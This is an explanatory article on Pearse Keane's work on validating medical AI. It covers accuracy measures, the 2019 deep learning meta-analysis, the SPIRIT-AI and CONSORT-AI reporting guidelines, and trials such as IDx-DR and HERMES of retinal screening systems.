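# Pearse Keane on clinical validation and reporting standards for medical AI

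## Keane's role and the kinds of evidence for medical AI

Clinical validation of medical AI tests whether software that reads scans, predicts illness or recommends treatment benefits patients. Researchers usually call such a product an AI intervention, meaning a health intervention that depends on an AI component to serve its purpose. Much of the published evidence on AI interventions covers only how often the software is right on data that a hospital already had. Pearse Keane, an eye doctor and researcher in London, has argued that this is not enough. Keane also worked with others on the problem, contributing to a 2019 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) and a pair of 2020 guidelines, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. The guidelines cover what researchers should state when they plan or publish a trial of an AI intervention.

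Keane is Professor of Artificial Medical Intelligence at University College London, a consultant ophthalmologist at Moorfields Eye Hospital and director of INSIGHT, a Moorfields research hub with a very large collection of eye data. Keane also began the hospital's collaboration with Google DeepMind in 2015, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Professor Pearse Keane awarded The Royal Society's Gabor Medal 2025*. The meta-analysis, the guidelines and a later study of how far trials follow CONSORT-AI were all written by groups, and their conclusions belong to those groups. The meta-analysis, *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019), found deep learning and health professionals about equally accurate. Keane is the sixteenth of its 17 authors. The last places in medical papers usually go to senior researchers,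 but the order does not show who did what. For the guidelines, Keane sat on a 15-member Steering Group that oversaw the methods. A four-person Operations Team of Xiaoxuan Liu, Samantha Cruz Rivera, Melanie Calvert and Alastair Denniston drafted them, and a wider group of experts voted on the result, according to *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020). In *Pearse A. Keane*, a profile in The Ophthalmologist, Keane said Liu led the guidelines. Keane wrote the later CONSORT-AI study with 19 others, including Martindale and Ng, its first two authors.

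### Sensitivity and specificity

Researchers usually score a system that looks for disease on its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Suppose a clinic photographs the retinas of 100 people with diabetes, and a specialist's examination finds that 20 of them have diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. An AI system flags 18 of those 20, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 72 of the other 80, so its specificity is also 90%. Both calculations assume the specialist's examination is correct, so any mistakes in it carry over into the figures.

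The chance that a flagged person is ill depends on how common the disease is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. In this clinic the system flags 26 people, 18 of them correctly, so a flag is right about seven times in ten. In a population where only 2% have the disease, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 18 of the 20 ill people in every 1,000, along with 98 of the 980 who are well. Fewer than one in six of those 116 flags would be right.

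Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Most systems compute a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold score at which the system flags someone. With a lower threshold, the system might catch 19 of the 20 ill people but clear only 60 of the 80 healthy ones. A sensitivity without its specificity means very little, because a system that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

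### One system in five kinds of study

A company might build a system of this sort that takes photographs of the retina as its input data (the scans, measurements or text that an AI system needs to work) and outputs either "refer to a specialist" or "do not refer".

The company starts with data that is easy to get. A hospital gives it 10,000 old photographs that the hospital's specialists have already graded. The engineers build the system on 8,000 of them and test it on the other 2,000. This is a retrospective study, a test of a system on data collected before the study began. It is quick and cheap, and it can't harm patients. It shows the engineers whether the system can grade new photographs that resemble the ones it was built on. But the test photographs come from the same cameras and the same part of town as the other 8,000, and somebody may have thrown out the blurred ones years ago.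 Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions*, wrote that most evidence for AI in health was still of roughly this early kind, and that the comparator was often a poor match for real practice. For example, the comparator might be a doctor grading photographs at a desk, with no patient and no medical history.

So the company borrows photographs from a hospital abroad, which has another make of camera and older patients. External validation is a test on data from a different population or site than the data used to build the system. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the company knows that some of the system's accuracy depended on a peculiarity of the first hospital, though it may not know which one. Such peculiarities can be very hard to spot. Cruz Rivera and colleagues warn that changes to a medical image that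 are invisible to the human eye may completely alter the system's diagnosis. If sensitivity had stayed at 90%, that would have been much better evidence than the same figure from the first hospital, but it would still have been evidence about only one more hospital and old photographs. Many tests, like this one, are both external validations and retrospective studies.

In a prospective accuracy study, the company tests the system on patients enrolled as they arrive, rather than on archived images, and the system's output does not change their care. Nurses at six clinics photograph the next 1,000 people with diabetes who come in, and a specialist examines all of them without seeing the output. Twenty have retinopathy. The system gives no output for 50 people because a cataract or head movement has spoiled the picture, and those 50 include 4 of the 20 people with retinopathy. The system flags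 15 of the other 16.

The system's sensitivity is 94% (15 out of 16) among people with the disease who have a usable photograph, but 75% (15 out of 20) among everyone with the disease. The second figure matters more to a clinic that hopes to rely on the system, and a study of the tidy archive could not have produced it. The glossary by Cruz Rivera and colleagues defines a performance error as a case in which the AI system fails to perform as expected. This can include a failure to give any output, and the investigators specify which failures they will count. Even a thorough study of this kind doesn't show what doctors and patients do once they know the result, because nobody in the study acts on it.

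A randomised controlled trial assigns patients or clinics by chance to care with or without an intervention and compares the results. For example, the company could recruit 40 clinics and have a computer pick 20 at random to use the system while the rest carry on as before. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the system. If fewer patients in the first group have lost sight two years later, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, the system is probably the reason. Ibrahim and colleagues hold that randomised trials provide the strongest evidence for any intervention, including AI. They want trials of AI to take place in the setting where clinics will use it, make patient outcomes the main measure and check for later harms.

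Many randomised trials measure an intermediate outcome instead of the effect on patients' health. Four of the early AI trials that Cruz Rivera and colleagues cite were about detecting polyps or adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) during bowel examinations. Finding a growth helps prevent cancer, but how much it helps is a separate question. Even a good trial of the retinal system would not establish how well it works in clinics unlike the 40, or how well its next software version works. A trial with 4,000 patients could also easily miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

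Monitoring after deployment picks up some of this. Once the system is in ordinary use, the company and the clinics record how many people it flags each month, how many photographs it cannot read, and how many flagged patients turn out to be healthy. A jump in any of these may mean that a clinic has bought a new camera or that an update has gone wrong. Cruz Rivera and colleagues call it vital to document each software change by version and to have a solid surveillance plan, because even small changes can have serious consequences for safety. Monitoring is weakest for the people whom the system clears. Most of them never see a specialist, so a missed case may surface years later or not at all, and nobody can work out the true sensitivity from the clinic's records. Monitoring also lacks a comparison group, so if blindness in the district falls, the cause might be a new diabetes drug rather than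 the system.

Few products had reached this stage when the guideline writers checked. In May 2019 Cruz Rivera and colleagues searched the main US trial registry and found 316 registered trials of AI interventions. Investigators had completed 62 of them and published results for seven.

### Accuracy and clinical effectiveness

Clinical effectiveness is whether patients end up better off because a clinic uses the system. A system can be as accurate as expected and still fail to help patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 20 of whom have retinopathy, suppose the local hospital can see 30 new eye patients a year. At first, family doctors fill those places by judgement, referring people with poorly controlled blood sugar or failing sight, and 5 of the 30 turn out to need treatment. Then the district buys the system, which has 90% sensitivity and specificity, as advertised, and flags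 116 people. The hospital still has 30 places and fills them in order of arrival. Since 18 of the 116 have retinopathy, about 5 of the 30 will too. The hospital therefore treats about as many people as before, and the number who go blind doesn't change.

An accuracy study in this district would give an excellent result, and a randomised trial with sight as its outcome would show no benefit. The remedy would be more appointments or a rule that puts the worst cases first, not a change to the software. The district is invented, but people who run eye screening know these obstacles. In *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care*, Steinzor and Armstrong (2026) name cost, staffing and referral partnerships among the factors that will determine whether AI screening reaches the patients at highest risk. They add that understaffed clinics often lack the time to take the photographs. This is the judgement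 of a practitioner, Grayson Armstrong of Massachusetts Eye and Ear, and not a measurement, though it fits Cruz Rivera and colleagues' point that health outcomes may depend critically on how people interact with the system.

A system with a sensitivity of only 75% might still save a good deal of sight in a region where nobody examines eyes, provided that patients can get treatment. Sometimes accuracy is nearly enough to predict how patients will fare. If the system replaces a human grader in a screening programme that already works, flags the same people at the same speed, and nothing changes after the flag, then patients should fare about as well as before. That inference depends on those conditions, which an accuracy study does not test.

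### Reporting guidelines, and why they are not design rules

Readers can judge whether the retinal system's sensitivity was 94% or 75% only if the paper reports what happened to the 50 people without a usable photograph. A reporting guideline is a checklist of the minimum information that a study's protocol or report must include.

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) covers reports of finished randomised trials. It has a checklist and a diagram showing how many participants entered the trial, dropped out and reached the analysis. It dates from 1996, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version. SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) is the equivalent for protocols. Investigators use a protocol to set out a trial's rationale, methods and ethical arrangements before it starts, and funders,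 ethics committees and regulators rely on it. SPIRIT appeared in 2013, and *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) updated it.

The two guidelines work best together. If the protocol for the 40-clinic trial names loss of sight at two years as the main outcome, and the published report leads with referrals at three months, anyone who reads both documents can see the switch. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to the 2013 version of SPIRIT, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 to the 2010 version of CONSORT. The new items cover matters that would never come up in a drug trial, such as the software version. Both guidelines apply only to clinical trials. Accuracy studies, which Ibrahim and colleagues say made up most evaluations of AI at the time, fall under STARD-AI and TRIPOD-AI, which other groups were then still writing.

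A study can follow these checklists and still be poor. A team could test the retinal system only on patients whose photographs come out sharp, compare it with first-year trainees and count referrals after one week. If the paper stated all of that plainly, it could satisfy every item and still describe a weak trial. Another team might randomise 40 clinics and follow patients' sight for two years, but not report which software version the clinics ran. That trial might be excellent, but a hospital reading the paper couldn't tell whether the product on sale is the one that worked. Cruz Rivera and colleagues say their guidance "does not aim to be prescriptive" about the methods of AI trials. It aims to let others see and judge those methods. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* opens with a quotation from the statistician Douglas Altman, who held that readers "should not have to infer what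 was probably done".

Reporting rules may still improve trial design indirectly. A team that must state in its protocol how it will handle unreadable photographs has to decide this before the first patient arrives, and may notice that it had no plan. Ibrahim and colleagues expect this kind of benefit but describe it as potential. Confirming it would require comparing trials planned with and without the checklist.

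## The 2019 comparison of deep learning with health professionals

By 2019, reports of software beating doctors at diagnosis had caused much excitement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved more than 30 AI algorithms for healthcare, according to the University of Birmingham's *Artificial intelligence may be as effective as health professionals at diagnosing disease*. By early 2026, the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled devices, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

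Most of the excitement was about deep learning, in which a computer adjusts a large network of simple calculations until its outputs match labelled examples, such as scans that specialists have already diagnosed. Liu and colleagues gathered the studies that compared deep learning with health professionals at detecting disease in medical images. Their figures cover software published by June 2019.

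### From 31,587 records to 14 studies

The team searched four databases for studies of any disease published since January 2012. They excluded studies of waveforms, such as heart tracings, and studies of how well software outlines a structure in an image rather than how well it detects disease.

The search returned 31,587 records, and 82 studies, covering 147 groups of patients, met the criteria. Of these, 69 gave enough data for a contingency table, which counts the ill people flagged and missed and the well people flagged and cleared. Sensitivity in the 69 studies ranged from 9.7% to 100%, with a mean of 79.1%, and specificity from 38.9% to 100%, with a mean of 88.3%. Only 25 studies included an external validation, and only 14 of those tested the software and the professionals on the same sample. If doctors are tested on one hospital's scans and the software on another's, the difference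 between their scores may come from the scans.

Alastair Denniston, who led the review, said the team had looked at over 20,500 articles and that less than 1% were robust enough for independent reviewers to have high confidence in them. The total is lower than 31,587, probably because the same article often appears in several databases; AuntMinnieEurope's *Lancet: Many AI studies lack quality and depth* refers to "more than 20,000 unique abstracts". David Curtis, a geneticist at University College London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at the effectiveness of AI* that only 14 of more than 20,000 studies were good enough to use, and that readers could safely ignore almost all the rest.

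That is too harsh, because the criteria filtered for topic as well as quality. They would have excluded even an excellent study if it never compared its software with a professional. The 82 studies that did address the question are a fairer starting point. About 30% of them had an external validation, and 17% had both an external validation and a comparison with professionals on the same sample, which is still a poor record.

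### The pooled results

In the 14 studies, deep learning and the professionals had nearly the same scores.

| | Deep learning | Health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 87.0% (83.0–90.2) | 86.4% (79.9–91.0) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 92.5% (85.1–96.4) | 90.5% (80.6–95.7) |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a study's data. If researchers repeated the study many times with new data, and their statistical assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

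The intervals for deep learning and for professionals overlap almost completely. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, points out that overlap alone does not rule out a difference. Suppose one test scores 80% and another, on different patients, scores 86%, each give or take 4 points. The intervals overlap between 82% and 84%. But the two scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once, so the margin of error on the 6-point gap is about 5.7 points, not 8, and the gap is just statistically significant.

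The gaps in the 2019 review are much smaller than that, at 0.6 points for sensitivity and 2.0 for specificity, so the data give no good reason to think that either side was better, but they don't show that the two were equally good. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating them as independent, puts the true gap in sensitivity between 6 points in the professionals' favour and 7 in the software's. For specificity, the range is from about 7 points in the professionals' favour to 11 in the software's. A proper analysis would account for both sides having read the same images, and might give narrower ranges.

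Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that to claim equivalence, researchers must choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues call the two performances "equivalent" but give no such margin. A hospital willing to accept a loss of 3 percentage points of sensitivity could not tell from the pooled figures whether deep learning met that standard. Liu and colleagues are more guarded in the full paper, where they "cautiously state" the equivalence, according to Radiology Business.

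The pooled figures also come from the most accurate result in each study. A study may report several results, for example because it tested several algorithms, and the best one reflects luck as well as quality. If five algorithms all had a true sensitivity of 85% and each was tested on a different 100 ill people, the top score would by chance average about 89%. In its account, the university accordingly says that deep learning detects disease in 87% of cases "at best". The abstract's wording suggests that the team picked the professionals' results in the same way. If so, both sets of figures are too high, and the effect on the gap between them depends on how many results were available for each.

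### The same accuracy in screening and in a specialist clinic

Suppose a screening programme examines 1,000 people, 5% of whom have the disease, and a specialist clinic examines 1,000 referred patients, half of whom have it. The results at the pooled sensitivity and specificity would be as follows.

| Per 1,000 people | Screening (5% ill): deep learning | Screening (5% ill): professionals | Clinic (50% ill): deep learning | Clinic (50% ill): professionals |
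|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 44 | 43 | 435 | 432 |
| Ill and missed | 6 | 7 | 65 | 68 |
| Well but flagged | 71 | 90 | 38 | 48 |
| Share of flags that are right | 38% | 32% | 92% | 90% |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 0.7% | 0.8% | 12% | 13% |

In the screening programme, most of the people whom the software flags are well, so a flag is a reason for another test, not a diagnosis. An all-clear is fairly safe, since fewer than one in 100 people who get one are ill. In the clinic, a flag nearly confirms the disease, but about one in eight of the people whom the software clears has it. A specialist who sent them all home would be making a serious mistake, even though the system is as accurate on paper as the one in the screening programme.

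The estimate that the software would produce 19 fewer false alarms in screening is uncertain because it depends on an uncertain 2-point difference in specificity. The confidence interval for the software's specificity corresponds to anywhere from 34 to 142 false alarms.

The table also uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both places, although they often differ. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. One reason is that hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. In their invented example, a test for bacterial infection scores 97% on both measures when researchers compare hospital patients who have infections with patients from an orthopaedic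 clinic. In the general population it scores 72% and 92%. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result means a 78% chance based on the hospital figures but 50% based on the general population figures. If the 14 studies drew mainly on hospital patients, a screening programme should expect the software to find fewer than 44 of the 50 ill people.

### Weaknesses in the underlying studies

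Only four studies gave the professionals the additional clinical information they would normally use in a diagnosis, according to the University of Birmingham. A radiologist who knows that a patient has smoked for 40 years and is coughing up blood will interpret a faint shadow on the lung differently from one who has only the image. Withholding this information probably lowered the professionals' scores, though nobody can tell from these studies by how much.

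Few studies were prospective and took place in real clinics. Most used existing datasets, Liu and colleagues wrote in a passage quoted by Radiology Business. The labels marking patients as ill or well mostly came from hospital records kept for other purposes, such as routine notes or radiology reports, and the criteria for disease were often vague. This can distort the scores. If a label comes from a radiologist's mistaken report, software that makes the same mistake is marked correct, and a professional who makes the right diagnosis is marked wrong.

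Most studies also did not report missing data. Leaving out difficult cases, like the unreadable retinal photographs in the earlier example, could raise the scores of both the software and the professionals. The finding that they performed almost equally might therefore hold even if both scores are too high.

Pooling the results was also a problem because the 25 studies with external validation covered 13 specialty areas. According to AuntMinnieEurope, only breast cancer and skin cancers had more than three studies each. Paul Leeson, an Oxford cardiologist who founded a company that applies AI to heart scans, told the Science Media Centre that the authors had to "lump together" completely different medical problems and types of imaging. A hospital choosing software for chest X-rays can't treat the pooled 87% as a forecast of how well that software will perform.

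### Headlines and objections

In its headline, the university said that AI "may be" as effective as health professionals. Other outlets dropped the "may", as in Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI Is as Effective as Humans at Diagnosing Disease* (2019). In headlines listed by NHFT Libraries (2019), the Guardian called AI "equal with human experts" and the Daily Telegraph called machines "as good" as doctors.

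These headlines had some basis, since the abstract uses the word "equivalent", but they left out how few studies supported that finding. The articles under them were often more careful. Chief Healthcare Executive, for example, said in its subheading that few studies had compared deep learning and health professionals on the same sample.

The researchers were also worried about the bolder claim that AI had overtaken doctors. Adams reports in *AI Able to Diagnose Illness as Accurately as Doctors, Study Finds* that Liu said of such headlines that AI "can at best be equivalent". Liu's statement goes further than the data too, because the intervals are consistent with the software being several points better or several points worse.

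In a commentary published with the review, Tessa Cook, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that anyone could usefully compare AI with a doctor in the real world, where data are "messy, elusive, and imperfect". Cook wrote that researchers did not even agree on what counts as agreement, so they could hardly know whether a given model was better than a given human. For example, one study might mark a reading as correct when it matches a biopsy, and another when it matches the majority view of three radiologists. Cook also feared that people would take the result as a reason to do without human doctors, and suggested concluding instead that "AI is no worse than humans, but the data are sparse". The caveat about sparse data clearly improves on the headlines, but 14 studies with wide intervals can't establish "no worse" any more than they can establish "equivalent".

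Leeson objected that doctors are unlikely to use AI results in isolation and will combine them with other information, so comparing doctors with AI has little bearing on most uses. Franz Kiraly, a statistician at University College London, thought the more important point was that "the general standard of evaluating performance of AI is shoddy".

Another review soon supported Kiraly's view. In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined the design and claims of studies comparing deep learning with expert clinicians. According to Healthcare in Europe's *AI outperforming doctors*, many of the studies claiming that AI matched or outperformed experts were of poor quality and arguably exaggerated. The cardiologist Eric Topol was an author of both reviews, so they were not wholly independent.

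### Later meta-analyses

Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, covered 83 studies of generative AI, mostly general-purpose language models. In most of these studies the model had to produce a diagnosis in its own words, so the researchers measured the share of cases it diagnosed correctly rather than sensitivity and specificity for a single disease. That share was 52.1%, which isn't comparable to the 87% from 2019 because naming the right disease out of hundreds is much harder than deciding whether one particular disease is present.

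Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians. Expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate than the models (95% interval 4.4 to 27.1), and physicians overall were 9.9 points more accurate (95% interval −2.3 to 22.0). Takita and colleagues report the overall result as no significant difference, but the interval is also compatible with a very large one. They rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, often because the test set was small or because nobody could tell whether the cases were in the model's training data. The results are also out of date, since the studies date from June 2024 or earlier and most often tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced.

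Reviews of image-reading software for a single disease are closer to the 2019 question, and in some recent ones AI clearly outperforms clinicians. *Performance of Deep Learning in Classifying Age-Related Macular Degeneration From Images* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies of this common cause of blindness in older people. In distinguishing diseased retinas from normal ones, deep learning had a sensitivity of 98%, compared with 75% for senior ophthalmologists. However, the 98% comes from 27 studies and the 75% from only three of them, so the two figures are largely based on different patients. All but two of the 28 studies were retrospective, and Zhu and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

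*Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (2026) avoids the problem of different patients by comparing AI with clinicians in eight studies that tested both on the same patients. AI had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 88%, compared with 77% and 80% for clinicians. These gaps are larger than those Liu and colleagues found, but the studies did not include the paired statistical tests that this design allows. Same-sample comparisons are still scarce in some fields. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* (2026) covers 71 studies, only eight of which tested AI directly against physicians.

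## Keane's case for prospective trials

A year before the meta-analysis, Keane and Topol argued in *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis* (2018) that accuracy on stored data is not enough. Their editorial accompanied a trial of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. The FDA had approved IDx-DR in April 2018 based on that trial, making it the first AI system on the US market that could give a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images.

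Keane and Topol argued that good results on stored data are unlikely to carry over fully to clinics. External validation is necessary but can't replace a study in a working clinic. Even a prospective accuracy study doesn't establish whether patients benefit. They concluded that "prospective interventional studies should be required", meaning studies in which the software's output changes people's care. They allowed that randomised trials "may not be feasible or warranted in every case", but didn't say how to identify those cases.

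### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics, where trained operators ran the software. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. A specialist reading centre graded the photographers' images, and its grades served as the correct answers.

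The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8–91.2) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3–92.7). Abràmoff and colleagues reported that its sensitivity exceeded the 85% target agreed with the FDA beforehand. The estimate was above the target, but as Keane and Topol pointed out, the interval extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity may be below the target.

The analysis also left out 40 people whose images the reading centre could not grade. When Abràmoff and colleagues counted all 40 as errors, a deliberately harsh assumption, sensitivity fell to 80.7% (76.7–84.2). The whole interval was below the target but above 75%, the level the investigators had set in advance as too low.

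Keane and Topol also noted that too few participants had severe retinopathy to show how well the software detects the cases that need urgent treatment. They cautioned that sensitivity could be lower in ordinary screening than in the trial. Because disease was scarce at first, the investigators had sought out patients with poorly controlled diabetes, who may have more advanced retinopathy.

### Accuracy on stored data and in the clinic

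Keane and Topol argued that tests on stored data overstate software's accuracy. They noted that earlier retrospective studies of retinal AI had reported higher accuracy than the IDx-DR trial, with an area under the curve (AUC) as high as 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect system.

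An AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, while the trial's sensitivity and specificity describe a single threshold, so the difference between an AUC of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 87.2% is not a 12-point drop. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, the IDx-DR result corresponds roughly to an AUC of 0.96. Under the same assumption, a system with an AUC of 0.99 would have a sensitivity of about 98% at the trial's specificity, which is still some 10 points above the trial's sensitivity.

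Part of that gap probably comes from the reference standard. The retrospective studies compared software with ophthalmologists' grades of photographs or scans. The IDx-DR trial compared the software with a reading centre that also had wider photographs and OCT scans, so the centre could find disease that the software's own images did not show. The studies also tested different software on different patients. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for Keane and Topol's claim.

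Accuracy does not always fall when AI systems are used outside archived data. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a rival system called EyeArt received FDA clearance in 2020 with a sensitivity of 95.5%, and software in a prospective study in Thailand matched retina specialists. A fairer test of whether accuracy falls would follow one system from archived data to the clinic, as researchers later did with the system Keane helped build.

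### From accuracy to benefit

Keane and Topol thought that machine-learning researchers already understood the need for external validation but were less aware of what a prospective study adds. Such a study includes the work of taking the photographs, for example. In a clinic, a staff member has to find time to photograph the patient, and IDx-DR requires one particular camera, which cost about $18,000. Keane and Topol doubted that a system that needs a person to take the photograph was really autonomous.

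Besides the software's accuracy, Keane and Topol wanted to know whether people screened with it would keep their sight at least as well as other patients.

Their precedent was computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. In 2015, after insurers had paid extra for the software for years, a large study concluded that it did not make mammography more accurate and might lead to missed cancers.

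The precedent is a good argument for testing software together with the doctors who use it, before it comes into wide use. It is a weaker argument for randomised trials with patient outcomes, because the 2015 study measured diagnostic accuracy with and without the software. A prospective accuracy study of radiologists using the tool might have exposed the problem.

In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and colleagues (2019) described a randomised trial closer to Keane and Topol's point. It tested software that interprets recordings of a baby's heartbeat during labour, and found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies. Kelly and colleagues took this as a warning that greater accuracy does not necessarily help patients. Like Keane and Topol, they called randomised trials the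 gold standard but said they were not always feasible.

### The Moorfields-DeepMind system

In 2016 Keane led a collaboration in which Moorfields shared a million retinal images with Google DeepMind. Two years later the team published a system that reads OCT scans and recommends whether, and how urgently, a patient should see a specialist. It performed as well as leading ophthalmologists. Keane hoped that a person with blurred vision could have a scan at a high-street optometrist and learn at once whether the cause was a sight-threatening disease. DeepMind cautioned at the time that the system would first need "rigorous clinical trials and regulatory approval", according to ITPro's *DeepMind’s AI can detect eye disease as accurately as world-leading doctors*.

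In February 2024 Keane told an optical trade show that after six years the system was "not in real-world use", and that this showed how hard such systems are to implement (AOP, *Professor Pearse Keane on the transformative power of AI*). A year later Keane gave Jones a fuller explanation (*The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, 2025). A research paper rests on experimental code, but a medical device needs every line of code to be reliable and documented. Regulators want clinical evidence from different regions, and separate evidence for every make of scanner on which a company says the software works. That matters because these systems are, in Keane's words, "quite brittle". A hospital is also badly placed to provide customer support or to face a lawsuit from a patient abroad who goes blind. Nobody had settled who would pay, and Keane thought the NHS would not do so without strong evidence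 of better health or lower costs.

Most of these obstacles are commercial or legal, so more trials alone would not have put the system into clinics. But a trial is the obvious way to get the evidence Keane says the NHS would want.

In May 2025 Moorfields, University College London and the scanner maker Topcon founded the company Cascader to turn their algorithms into products, with Keane as chief medical advisor. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *New company launched to advance AI-driven eyecare* (2025) describes those algorithms as "currently used for research purposes only". There appears to have been no announcement since then that any hospital or optometrist uses the 2018 system in routine care.

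### What HERMES tested

*Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which Keane co-authored, reports the results of HERMES, a prospective UK trial of the system. The researchers randomly assigned 26 optometry practices either to refer patients in the usual way or to send patients' scans to hospital specialists for remote review. With usual referral, 24 of 38 urgent referrals turned out not to be urgent, compared with 1 of 27 with remote review.

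Those remote reviewers were human, so the randomised comparison provides no evidence about AI. The team assessed AI in a separate prospective accuracy study alongside the trial, but the system could process scans from only 204 of the 396 people. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues explain why in a longer account of the project, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025). The system supported scanners from just two of the manufacturers whose machines the practices used, and 30% of the images from those scanners had an unsuitable size or format.

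Among the 204 people, the system recommended referral for 96% of those who needed it, but it cleared only 20% of those who did not (95% interval 8–37%). The published percentages imply that 35 people did not need a referral and that the system referred 28 of them. It was better at identifying urgent cases, but not as good as the specialists.

| Decisions about urgent referral | Sensitivity | Specificity |
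|---|---|---|
| AI system, on scans it could process | 74% | 90% |
| Optometrists, usual referral | 74% | 80% |
| Hospital specialists, remote review | 96% | 99% |

The three rows cover different groups of patients, few of whom needed an urgent referral, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap between the specialists and the other two is large enough to take seriously.

Much of the system's low specificity (20%) may reflect a disagreement about whom to refer. The system applies fixed rules to the scan alone, while the specialists also considered the patient's history and wishes. When Sharma and colleagues judged the system by its own rules, every referral it recommended was correct. However, they made that comparison after the main analysis, and a hospital with too few appointments would still have to see the extra patients.

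HERMES supports Keane and Topol's first claim better than their own comparison did. A system that had matched experts in the laboratory was unusable for nearly half the patients and followed referral rules that specialists did not share. If the people with unusable scans needed referral as often as the others, the system would have identified only about half of those who needed it. HERMES is not a perfect before-and-after test, because the patients and the reference standard had changed. It also does not show whether the system benefits patients, since no trial has yet assigned them to care with or without it.

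Keane's best-known systems became known through retrospective studies, which he and Topol called insufficient in their editorial. These systems include the 2018 system and RETFound, a general-purpose model of retinal images that Keane's group published in 2023 for others to adapt. This does not contradict the editorial, because Keane and Topol never said that researchers should skip retrospective studies, and Keane described the 2018 work to Jones as a proof of concept.

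The objection is stronger where AI is already in use. In The Ophthalmologist's *Optimizing nAMD Treatment with AI* (2026), Keane said that a team in Bangladesh was already using RETFound to check eyes on a remote island with no health centre. Keane cited no outcome trial of that service. The islanders would otherwise have had no eye examination, which weakens the case for waiting for a trial, and they can reach an ophthalmologist by radio link. Keane also expects clinicians to keep reviewing AI systems' recommendations for the foreseeable future.

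### The cost and pace of trials

HERMES also shows how slow trials can be. Its funding contract began in March 2020, recruitment ended three years later, and the full report came out in December 2025, when the AI model was more than seven years old.

Trials that measure sight also need to be very large. Suppose 1% of people lose sight within two years under ordinary screening, and AI screening would halve this. Researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomised whole clinics. Keane and Topol foresaw a version of this problem when they warned that disease is rare in screening populations.

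Keane and Topol pointed out that most medical AI does not keep learning while in use, so it would not change by itself during a trial. The makers of IDx-DR locked it before its trial, so the investigators tested the same version throughout. But a company may want to replace a locked version long before the results arrive. Kelly and colleagues preferred occasional updates, each with a full evaluation, to continuous updates that might let performance drift.

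How much a software update affects a trial's findings depends on what the trial measured. A sensitivity of 87% applies only to the version tested. But if patients did better because they got their results on the day of the scan, a newer version that is at least as accurate and as fast should bring the same benefit. So it may be reasonable to run a randomised trial once for a way of organising care, and cheaper accuracy checks for every new version.

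### Silent trials and monitoring

One such check is a silent trial, a prospective accuracy study in which the software runs in the normal workflow but clinicians do not see its output. Ariel Ong, a researcher at University College London, recommended silent trials alongside interventional studies in a 2025 interview with Arun Thirunavukarasu, an editor at Eye News. Ong had led a review of 36 AI tools for eye images that regulators in Europe, Australia or the US had approved, and 19% of them had no published peer-reviewed evidence on accuracy or outcomes. Companies may have given regulators more evidence, but hospitals choosing a product can't see it.

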